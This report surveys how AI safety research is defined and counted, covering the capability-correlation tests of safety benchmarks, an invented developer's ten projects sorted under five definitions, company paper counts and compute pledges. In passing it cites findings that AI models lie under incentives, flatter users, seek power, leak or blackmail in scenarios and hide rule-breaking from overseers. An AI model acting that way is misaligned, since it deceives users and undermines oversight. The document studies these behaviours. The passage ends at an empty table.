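The idea predates today's language models. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for differential technological development, which means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and delaying dangerous ones. For example, a vaccine is worth far more if it is ready before an engineered virus than a year after it.

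Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied this idea to individual research projects. They argue that greater intelligence can help or harm safety, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes but also do more damage in the wrong hands. If a project raises both a safety score and general capability, it is unclear whether it reduced total risk. They call the added capability a "capabilities externality". They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, preferably without raising capability.

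Safety and capability often improve together. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that training a language model to satisfy users can pass for teaching it human values, but it also makes the model more capable because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness combines accuracy, which is an ordinary capability, with honesty and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration.

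To show that a method improves safety by more than greater capability would have anyway, Hendrycks and Mazeika would measure its effect on both a safety test and ordinary tests of ability. Suppose that, across a developer's past models, each extra point on a general test came with half a point on a test of spotting unusual inputs. A new method adds 12 points to the general score and 10 to the safety score. The general gain would normally have brought 6 safety points, so the method added 4 more than expected. A more cautious assessor would still prefer a method that added 4 safety points and left the general score unchanged.

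Some researchers object that they need stronger models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can use the stronger models other people build. By this reasoning, a company would count the cost of building a stronger model as capabilities spending, even if its safety team needed the model for experiments.

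### How the correlation test works

Hendrycks later contributed the idea for *Safetywashing*, in which Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks instead of methods. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 ordinary tests, including maths problems, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled every test to the same average and spread, so that none would dominate.
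2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. A model's result on this mix is its capability score. For chat models, this single score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results.
3. They collected the same models' scores on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
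4. They ranked the models by capability and by safety, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. A result of 100% means that the order is identical, −100% means that it is reversed, and 0% means that the rankings are unrelated.

They also repeated the last step with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 of 26 chat models whose compute they could estimate. The results were usually similar.

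The table applies the procedure to five invented models and two capability tests. With only two tests, the method gives them equal weight.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.9 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 35 | 55 | −0.7 | 45 | 75 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 65 | 75 | 1.2 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 1.9 | 70 | 55 |

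When no models tie, the formula for *n* models is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C change places. Each is one rank out, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 90%. For jailbreak resistance, the models are 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3 ranks out, so the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation is −30%. A developer could expect a better truthfulness score just from building a stronger model, but not better resistance to jailbreaks.

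### High and low correlations

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at how closely ordinary capability tests correlate with one another. The average was 67.5%, so researchers learn little from a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capability that a capability test wouldn't show. They treat anything below 40% as low, which is a convention. They set no exact threshold for "high", but conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track capability.

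| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on overseeing stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
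| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

More capable models were better at recognising moral norms, but they also sought power and flattered users more. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability, because plausible arguments were a poor guide to the correlations they found.

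Whether calibration appears to improve with capability depends on how it is measured. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards a model for being right. Another, root mean square calibration error, captures only the mismatch between confidence and results, and its correlation was 20.1%. Classifying research by topic would count work on either measure as safety research, but a developer could improve a model's Brier score just by making the model more accurate.

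Ren and colleagues recommend that people who propose a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and try to keep it low. They also recommend that developers claim better safety only when they have improved it relative to capability. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, though, because scores assigned by coin toss would also have a correlation close to zero.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

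Some of the same researchers then tried to separate honesty from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gave models a reason to lie about a fact, then asked about the same fact neutrally to find out what they believed. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. This supports the advice to measure honesty separately, but the scoring may exaggerate the result. Under the benchmark's definition, a model with no consistent belief can't lie, so some small models may look honest because they lack the knowledge to contradict themselves.

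*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports similar checks on models released in 2024 and 2025. One of its two measures of general knowledge was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that its creators had proposed for research on overseeing stronger models. Ren and colleagues had found that GPQA had a 77.7% correlation with capability and argued that it was a capability benchmark. The table shows how the combined knowledge score correlated with three other results, before and after Wang and colleagues added newer models.

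| Outcome | 2024–25 models | Expanded set of up to 41 models |
|---|---|---|
| Success at customer-service tasks | 60% | Not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −44% | −16% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 8% | 34% |

The two safety correlations stay below 40% in both sets, so general knowledge alone doesn't seem to explain either outcome. But the figures are unstable. In the expanded set, the jailbreak correlation's likely range is 3% to 60%, and Wang and colleagues can't rule out that chance produced the changes between the two sets. An early comparison of two safety benchmarks found a correlation of −64% across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 2% with 18 models.

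Two other studies also found that safer behaviour does not simply follow from greater capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, reports that general capability is "largely decoupled" from this inclination. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the worst results despite its high general ranking, while Claude 4 Sonnet did much better than most models ranked above it. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers how models apply human rights to people's lives, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability measure by 0.71 points and lowered the safety score by 0.09. The studies use different tests and measures of capability, so they support the general pattern but do not confirm any particular figure from 2024.

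### Why a correlation doesn't show what a project did

The correlations compare finished models, which differ in many ways at once. The *Safetywashing* researchers summarised their study in a post called *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. One commenter there pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training. A safety score could then rise alongside capability even if safety training caused the improvement in safety. The commenter added that someone could lower a correlation by choosing more models with safety measures applied.

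Among the five invented models, if E's developer had raised its jailbreak resistance from 55 to 80, the correlation would have gone from −30% to 50%. The benchmark would then look much more like a capability test because one company had done effective safety work.

Company decisions seem to matter. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that which company developed a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining differences in the blackmail and leak tests, and more than half for jailbreaks. They tested only a few models from each company and don't claim that the developers' methods caused the differences.

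One of the researchers behind *Safetywashing* agreed that the correlations were not causal and might not persist in stronger models or after new kinds of safety training. He defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which problems will remain as models grow, and thought comparisons made most sense between models trained with similar methods. That is a good defence for a funder choosing between research areas, but a company that has to classify one team's work needs evidence about that team's method.

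Weak models can also distort the results by failing to act. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight phone-operating agents in 700 situations where the next tap could do harm, such as paying for a subscription without asking. It recorded whether each agent acted safely, acted unsafely or did nothing useful. AutoGLM 9B, the weakest, avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time, about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest. But it chose the safe action only 19% of the time, compared with 62% for Gemini.

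Across the eight agents, the published figures give a correlation of about 30% between general phone skill and avoiding unsafe actions. If the safety score counts only safe actions, the correlation is about 74%. The correlation is therefore below or above the 40% mark depending on whether doing nothing useful counts as safe. Eight agents are too few for a firm estimate, but the example shows that a low correlation can come from a poor measure of safety.

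### Safety that improves with capability

A property can improve with capability and still matter a great deal. A medical chatbot that knows more is less likely to recommend a fatal dose, and patients benefit whether or not the developer calls the work safety research. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that companies will improve such properties anyway as they build stronger models, so safety researchers should concentrate on the problems that will remain. They add in their post that safety may get only a small share of computing power if AI systems start doing AI research, and that it would be a mistake to use it on work that mostly increases intelligence.

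This is an argument about priorities, much like a foundation's preference for neglected research. It doesn't follow that a team preventing dangerous medical answers has done no safety work.

Successful safety research may also raise the correlations. Ren and colleagues hope to find training methods that make safety improve automatically as models grow. If a method for resisting jailbreaks became standard and worked better in larger models, the jailbreak benchmark would start to correlate with capability. Someone applying the test later could wrongly conclude that jailbreak research had always been capabilities research. The correlations can also change sign without a new safety method. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more misconceptions, but even larger models did better.

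### Work that nobody can score

Much safety research has no suitable benchmark. For example, a proof about when an AI system would accept being switched off produces no score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and called for researchers to map what benchmarks can and can't measure.

Monitoring is also hard to score because a system that reads an agent's messages and alerts staff to sabotage may leave the agent's own scores unchanged, so a comparison of models would miss it. Measuring how many sabotage attempts the system catches would be more useful. *Safetywashing* also excludes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and studies only benchmarks that developers try to improve on. Building a diagnostic test could be valuable safety research even if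 its scores track capability almost perfectly.

Some effects on capabilities appear only after a project ends. Researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it has become a routine step in making commercial chatbots more useful. An assessor who measured the first experiments could not have seen this later use. Interpretability research could also have a delayed effect on capabilities if engineers used its findings to make models faster.

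### Auditing results or labelling projects

The differential-impact criterion works best after the fact. If a company cites a higher MT-Bench score as evidence of safer models, an auditor can check whether that benchmark mostly tracks capability. If it does, the company needs other evidence. For a particular method, the measurements Hendrycks and Mazeika propose are better evidence than correlations across models, because researchers can compare the same model before and after applying the method. Ren and colleagues say researchers easily drop the norm of holding the model constant. An auditor could insist on it if the company provided the model.

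Labelling projects in advance is much harder. If intuition is a poor guide even to benchmarks that already exist, a committee reading a project plan will often be wrong about methods that nobody has tried. The US National Science Foundation's rule against safety gains that are only by-products of better performance relies on predicting a project's effects, and the Singapore Consensus's phrase "merely more powerful" doesn't specify what to predict. A developer could ask teams to name their safety and capability measures before they start, which would make it harder to pick flattering results later, but it would still have to record their salaries before it knew the results.

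Failed research creates another problem. If a team spends $3 million on a method that changes neither safety nor capability, the method's measured differential impact is zero. A strict version of the criterion would exclude the $3 million from the safety total, while a criterion based on intent would include it.

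## Ten research projects sorted under each definition

Assessors can disagree about a project even when they use the same definition. Sorting one company's research under several definitions shows how much the choice of definition adds to that disagreement.

Suppose an invented AI developer does 1,000 researcher-years of work in a year, where one researcher-year is one person's work for a year. It spends 800 of them on making its models generally more capable, which none of the definitions below counts as safety research. It spends 20 on each of these projects:

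1. **Interpretability:** The team maps the signals inside a language model that appear before a harmful answer, so that monitors can catch them.
2. **Mixed training:** The team uses people's ratings to make a chatbot both more helpful and less harmful, and treats the two goals as equally important.
3. **Jailbreak defence:** The team uses circuit breaking, a method that interrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce a harmful answer.
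4. **Weapons test:** The team measures how much a chatbot would help someone without expert training to make a biological weapon.
5. **Deception test:** The team checks whether an AI agent that has broken a rule hides this from its overseers.
6. **Bias audit:** The team checks whether a general-purpose model that employers use to rank job applicants disadvantages some racial groups, so that the company can correct it.
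7. **Fewer factual errors:** The team trains a chatbot on checked sources. Its plan mentions both misled users and dissatisfied customers.
8. **Car vision:** The team helps self-driving cars to recognise pedestrians in fog.
9. **Liability paper:** A lawyer proposes rules on when AI developers should pay for harm that their models cause.
10. **Patching tool:** The team builds an AI agent that fixes flaws in widely used software before hackers exploit them, whether or not the hackers use AI.

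Each project makes up 2% of the developer's research. The table sorts them under the scope of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the 2025 technical call from Open Philanthropy, the Observatory definition from ETO, the frontier definition in *Whose Safety?* and the Safety Conception of Harding and Kirk-Giannini. A project is marked "in" or "out" even if that answer is only probable. It is marked "unclear" if the definition supports both answers or if the answer depends on something the project description doesn't specify. The low share counts only the projects marked "in", and the high share adds the unclear ones.

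| Project | Singapore Consensus | Technical call | Observatory definition | Frontier definition | Safety Conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpretability | In | In | In | In | In |
| 2. Mixed training | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | In | In |
| 3. Jailbreak defence | In | In | In | In | In |
| 4. Weapons test | In | Out | Unclear | In | In |
| 5. Deception test | In | In | In | In | In |
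| 6. Bias audit | Unclear | Out | In | Out | In |
| 7. Fewer factual errors | In | Out | Unclear | Out | Unclear |
| 8. Car vision | Out | Out | In | Out | In |
| 9. Liability paper | Out | Out | Out | Unclear | Unclear |
| 10. Patching tool | Unclear | Out | Out | Out | Unclear |
| **Low share** | **10%** | **6%** | **10%** | **10%** | **14%** |
| **High share** | **16%** | **8%** | **16%** | **12%** | **20%** |

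The developer could therefore report anything from 6% to 20% without changing what any of its staff do.

Three definitions give a low share of 10%, but each counts a different set of five projects. If the developer moved the staff of the weapons test and the factual-error project to capability work, its low share would fall to 6% under the Singapore Consensus but stay at 10% under ETO's definition.

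### The three projects that every definition admits

The interpretability project, the jailbreak defence and the deception test count as AI safety research under all five definitions. Together they make up 6% of the developer's research. Each is meant to stop a language model from behaving in ways its developer doesn't want.

The definitions include the interpretability project for different reasons. Open Philanthropy wanted research on using a model's internal signals to catch harmful actions. ETO includes explainability, and *Whose Safety?* includes work that gives general insight into how models reason. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count the project because it aims to prevent harm. Casper and Mindermann list interpretability, although they are unsure how much practical value it adds beyond simpler methods.

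Small changes could remove the first two projects from this common core. The interpretability project would not meet the Safety Conception if the team only wanted to make the model run faster. The jailbreak project would no longer fit the part of Open Philanthropy's call that names circuit breaking if the team had built a separate filter, because that part covers only improvements to a single model.

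Of the three, the deception test most clearly counts as AI safety research. Casper and Mindermann, Open Philanthropy and *Whose Safety?* all list deception or hiding dangerous behaviour as a subject. ETO's categories of alignment, monitoring and control cover it, and its purpose is clearly to prevent harm.

### Work that also makes a better product

Under three definitions, it is unclear whether the mixed training project counts as safety research. The Singapore Consensus's phrase "merely more powerful" doesn't settle how to treat work that makes AI both safer and more powerful, and its caution about safetywashing adds to the doubt.

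Open Philanthropy's 21 areas don't include ordinary training on people's ratings, but it expected to fund some work outside them. Almost any project could qualify under that exception, so the table applies it only to projects that might plausibly help with misaligned AI, the danger that prompted the call. ETO's rules on alignment and on general performance lead to opposite classifications.

The project counts as AI safety research under the other two definitions. *Whose Safety?* has a category for alignment training and includes papers in which safety is a "co-equal goal", as it is in this project. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list training on human preferences among the ways to reduce harm.

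The project on factual errors splits the definitions further:

- Casper and Mindermann include it. They list research on reducing false statements, whether the model is mistaken or dishonest, and mention training on appropriate data as one approach.
- Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants excludes work on hallucinations from its jailbreak area, and no other area covers the project.
- ETO usually excludes general gains in accuracy, but a chatbot that misinforms its users is also failing at its job in real use, so the project is unclear.
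- *Whose Safety?* puts truthfulness in a separate reliability class, partly to keep routine improvements from counting as safety.
- Under the Safety Conception, the answer depends on whether the team wants to protect users or mainly to keep customers.

### Cars and job applicants

Three definitions leave out the car project. The Singapore Consensus excludes self-driving cars by name, Open Philanthropy's call requires some relevance to language models, and *Whose Safety?* puts narrow vision systems in its reliability class.

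ETO includes the project because ETO's definition covers robustness in any AI system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition also includes it, because that definition covers all AI systems and the project is meant to prevent deaths.

The bias audit concerns a general-purpose model, so none of the definitions exclude it because of the type of system. ETO includes undesired bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count the audit because the company plans to use it to prevent discrimination. Open Philanthropy's call would exclude it because neither of the scenarios behind the call concerns discrimination.

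The rule on social bias in *Whose Safety?* places the audit under ethics. But one of the paper's safety categories covers tests of harmful and untrustworthy outputs, including biased ones, so the audit might count as safety if the team described it as a test of the model's safeguards.

It is unclear whether the audit counts as safety research under the Singapore Consensus. A model that discriminates by race is hardly trustworthy, but none of the priorities mentions racial bias. The closest are studies of how AI affects inequality. Casper and Mindermann warn that technical methods for balancing different people's views can distract from "systematic biases" in the way people build and use AI, but they don't turn that warning into a research priority.

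### Weapons, law and software

Most people would see the weapons test as safety research, and three definitions clearly cover it. Casper and Mindermann call for studies of this kind, *Whose Safety?* includes help with biological weapons in its definition, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini include tests of whether a model can explain how to make dangerous substances.

Open Philanthropy's technical call excludes the weapons test only because the funder had a separate call for better tests of what models can do. If the table also covered that call and the one on AI governance, the weapons test would be included, the liability paper's status would be unclear, and the range would rise from 6–8% to 8–12%.

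ETO's definition is harder to apply here. It includes testing and evaluation, but side effects have to result "directly and proximately from the actions of a deployed AI". A chatbot's dangerous answer meets that condition, but the attack itself may not, because a person would still have to make and use the weapon.

The liability paper is policy research, so it is outside the Singapore Consensus and probably outside ETO's definition. Open Philanthropy would have sent the lawyer to its governance call. *Whose Safety?* has a governance category under safety and a regulation category under ethics, and the paper could belong to either, depending on whether it is mainly about catastrophes or everyday harms.

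Harding and Kirk-Giannini count governance proposals that aim to reduce harm as AI safety research, but regard accountability as mainly a matter of justice for the people harmed. Liability rules can serve both purposes, since the threat of having to pay may prevent accidents and the payment compensates victims. The Safety Conception would include a paper on deterrence, but perhaps not one on fair compensation.

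The patching tool is on the Singapore Consensus's list of priorities but doesn't fit its scope rule, because it improves other software. ETO excludes the tool, just as it excludes the use of AI to detect network intruders. *Whose Safety?* covers research on securing AI systems, but not on using them to secure something else. Open Philanthropy's scenarios don't concern ordinary software flaws.

Under the Safety Conception, the patching tool counts if its purpose is to stop attacks that AI makes possible or easier. But hackers exploited software flaws long before they had AI, and the team wants to stop them whether or not they use AI.

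### Which choice causes most of the spread

Of the table's 50 verdicts, 25 are "out" or "unclear". Some of these have more than one cause, so deciding which choice mainly explains each one takes some judgement.

| Choice | Out | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems count | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Which harms count | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Which kinds of work count | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| What test a project must pass | 2 | 7 | 9 |

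The systems a definition covers explain only the verdicts on the car project. The harms it counts explain the verdicts on the bias audit, on the weapons test under ETO's definition, and on the liability paper under *Whose Safety?*. The kinds of work it includes explain most of the verdicts on the liability paper and the patching tool, and also explain why the technical call excludes the weapons test. The test it uses to decide whether a project qualifies explains all the verdicts on the mixed training and factual-error projects. It also explains the two unclear cases, which depend on the purpose of the liability paper and the patching tool.

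The test ranks first by only one verdict, and a different set of ten projects could reverse the order. Disagreement over kinds of work mostly produces firm exclusions, which a company can apply consistently once it has chosen a definition. The test produces most of the unclear verdicts, so two honest assessors could still report different shares after agreeing on the definition.

The equal size of the projects also hides how much the test matters. A real developer probably has far more people improving its chatbot's answers than writing about liability law. Suppose the invented developer moved 160 researcher-years from general capability work to the mixed training and factual-error projects, so that each had 100. The other eight projects would still have 20 each. The ranges would become:

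- 18–32% under the Singapore Consensus;
- 6–16% under Open Philanthropy's technical call;
- 10–32% under ETO's definition;
- 18–20% under the definition in *Whose Safety?*;
- 22–36% under the Safety Conception.

The gap between the lowest and highest figures would grow from 14 percentage points to 30, and those two projects would account for 20 of the 30. The test therefore causes most of the spread for a developer like this one, because so much of its work could count as either safety or product improvement. For a company that mainly built driving software, the choice of systems would probably matter more.

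## How developers' safety effort is counted now

The invented developer could work out its safety share because it knew how many researcher-years each project took. Outsiders don't know this about real developers, and none of the leading ones seems to publish a comparable figure. People who compare developers therefore count each one's published safety papers, rely on its promises, or ask experts to grade it.

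### Counting papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It includes technical research on "safe AI development", meaning the development of systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". It excludes fixes for systems already in use, technical work that supports regulation, and ways to protect society from AI.

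A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked for the company. The researchers checked the websites by hand and searched a preprint archive for titles containing particular safety terms. They put each paper in the category that fitted best.

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better ways to train models on human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
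| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design, for example through formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models built for study | 1 |
| **Total** | **80** |

They found no papers on two further approaches, safe interaction between AI systems and the control of models that might be misaligned.

The largest category is the hardest to classify because some of it resembles the invented developer's mixed training project. A stricter assessor who excluded it all would count 49 papers instead of 80. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

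The total also changed because an error in the study's code had excluded some relevant papers. The first version reported 61 papers, and the corrected total is 31% higher, although the definition stayed the same. The study's web page at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, gives the earlier total of 61 papers in eight approaches, so two people could cite the same study and give different numbers.

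The corrected count still missed some work. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), the LessWrong post that shared the study, the Google DeepMind researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the data missed about half of the output of the company's interpretability team. He named three missing papers, two blog posts that he thought were as good as Anthropic items in the count, and two more papers that would qualify under a wide scope.

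One of the study's researchers replied that neither the title search nor the company websites had turned up the missing papers. He decided not to add them, because correcting one company's list after a complaint would have been unfair to the others. The decision was reasonable, but it left the comparison between companies incomplete. Delaney and colleagues count 12 interpretability papers from Anthropic and suggest that the company's values and history may explain its strong interest in the subject. Seven more items from Google DeepMind would make Anthropic's lead look smaller.

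According to the reply, some of Anthropic's short research updates counted while similar posts from Google DeepMind didn't because Anthropic called its updates papers on its website, and the researchers accepted each company's own description. A company could therefore raise its total by labeling more of its posts as papers.

### A wider count with universities included

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much wider definition. It counted technical and policy research that identifies or reduces harm from AI, or makes models safer or more reliable, before and after release, so work on hallucinations, bias and copyright can qualify.

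"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 383 of them came from the five companies in the study (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The other 795 had authors from six American universities.

The share of company papers that are about safety depends on how one reads the published totals. The study lists 2,157 corporate papers under "all generative AI", but its overall total of 9,439 adds up only if the 383 safety papers are counted on top of those 2,157. If so, the share is 383 out of 2,540, or about 15%. If the 2,157 already includes the safety papers, as the label suggests, the share is 383 out of 2,157, or about 18%.

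Strauss and colleagues also calculated shares after dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. This method is fairer to joint projects than the rule Delaney and colleagues used. Under that rule, a paper with a student as first author and nine co-authors from OpenAI would not count for OpenAI unless the company put it on its website.

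The two studies aren't independent, because Strauss and colleagues took some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers from Delaney and colleagues' earlier dataset. Strauss and colleagues combined Google and DeepMind, while Delaney and colleagues left out Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023.

Strauss and colleagues were mainly concerned with what the papers covered rather than how many there were. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. This estimate comes from keyword searches, which would have missed papers that described the same problems in other words.

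Citations can show which research has influence, but they are a poor measure of effort, and a missing paper can distort them badly. Strauss and colleagues count 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research. Their data lack the final version of OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and would have raised that total by almost three-quarters.

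### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, includes a newer count in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence collected up to 3 June. One indicator is technical AI safety research.

This indicator counts research that is "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse". It includes interpretability, methods for overseeing stronger models, and tests for dangerous abilities. It excludes capability-focused research, papers on hallucinations, and the descriptive documents that accompany new models. A paper on reducing hallucinations could therefore add to a company's total in the count by Strauss and colleagues but not in this one.

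The table gives the papers for each company and its grade for the whole domain that contains the indicator, Existential Safety.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | D+ |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | F |
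| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |

Google DeepMind had 12 more papers than OpenAI but received a lower grade. Besides papers, the domain covers a company's strategy for very capable AI, its monitoring of models used internally, and its support for outside researchers. A panel of seven experts reviews the evidence, and each expert grades the domains that suit their expertise. They choose how much weight to give each indicator, so there is no separate score for research.

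If every indicator and domain had equal weight, research would make up about 4% of a company's overall grade. Readers can't tell whether the actual share is higher or lower, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The domain's grading scale also mainly covers strategy, and a company needs a comprehensive plan with quantitative safeguards to get an A. Some reviewers doubted that interpretability would prevent harm even if it detected problems, so more interpretability papers might not have impressed them.

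The grade is a sensible way to judge whether a company is prepared for extreme risks, because a company could have a large research programme and still have no credible plan for controlling its most capable systems. But the grade can't be used to measure research effort.

The paper count also doesn't show what share of each company's research is about safety. It includes 46 papers from Anthropic and 40 from Google DeepMind, but the companies publish very different amounts of other research. Strauss and colleagues, who divided credit among institutions, counted 62 generative AI papers from Anthropic and 969 from Google and DeepMind combined. Their study covers a different period, so the numbers don't give an exact share for either company, but they suggest that safety makes up a far larger part of what Anthropic publishes.

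Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks companies' safety practices, started the list of papers, and the institute extended it from July 2025 to May 2026. In his post about the earlier study, Stein-Perlman had called counting papers crude, because it ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that isn't a paper. The list is public, so anyone can check whether a listed paper fits the definition, but it would be much harder to find research that was wrongly left out.

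### What published papers can't show

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on resisting jailbreaks might help attackers, while a method that improves both safety and capability might help competitors. Some researchers also don't want to spend weeks writing up a result. Interpretability is usually safer to publish, so a count of papers may overstate how much of a company's research is on interpretability and understate how much is on robustness.

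Only four papers in Strauss and colleagues' database deal with content moderation and filtering. Companies do far more work on their filters than this count reflects, but the amount is hard to judge from the public literature.

Readers can also learn little from a paper about the resources behind it. One paper might take two people one month, and another might take 30 people a year and much of the company's computing power. If the company split the larger study into five short papers, its paper count would rise by four without any extra research.

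Safety's share of a company's papers also rises if the company withholds more of its capabilities research from competitors, because it then publishes fewer papers in total. This could easily happen, since Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind.

### Promises about computing power and budgets

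In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Over the next four years, it promised to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI's promise of computing power covered only the Superalignment programme, so it wouldn't have shown the total share the company used for safety even if OpenAI had kept it. Other safety teams might have used additional computing power, and some of the Superalignment team's work might have improved capabilities.

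OpenAI promised the team a share of a total that was fixed on the day of the announcement. If a company had 100,000 chips at the time of such a promise, the team would be entitled to 20,000. If the company had 1 million chips four years later, those 20,000 would be only 2%. The wording also left it unclear whether the team would get its full share from the start or gradually over the four years. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the team got its share, because the company didn't publish how much computing power it had or how much each team used.

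In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. These accounts agree, but outsiders can't tell how far the team's share fell below 20% without OpenAI's usage records.

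The best-known target for the whole industry comes from a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers. It called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This target covers money instead of computing power, and it is much broader than OpenAI's promise because it applies to the whole research budget and includes ethics.

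The one-third target is a judgement about priorities, and the article doesn't include accounting rules for checking whether a company has met it. When its ten projects were the same size, the invented developer would have missed the target under all five definitions. After enlarging the mixed training and factual-error projects, it could have claimed to meet the target, but only under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition and only by counting unclear projects. These shares measure staff time, so the company would also have had to work out what each project cost.

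Public funders can usually show how they spend their money. Companies seldom publish research budgets in enough detail for anyone to calculate how much goes to safety, so outsiders would have to take a company's word that it had met the target.

### Figures that developers gave in 2026

For the 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. It told companies to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. These instructions would have avoided some of the problems with counting papers.

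Five of the nine companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number for this question. It reported more than ten technical staff in its Safety Center, which works on preventing jailbreaks, building safety classifiers and other immediate product safety. Z.ai has no papers in the Index's research count, but that count covers published research on extreme risks, while Z.ai's safety staff work on current products. Z.ai didn't give its total number of researchers, so the share working on safety can't be calculated.

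OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams but did not give headcounts. OpenAI's list included interpretability, oversight and control, and tests for dangerous abilities. The lists are useful for learning that such teams exist, but readers can't tell from them whether a team has three people or 100.

Companies were more willing to give figures for their support of outside work. The Index includes these:

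| Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
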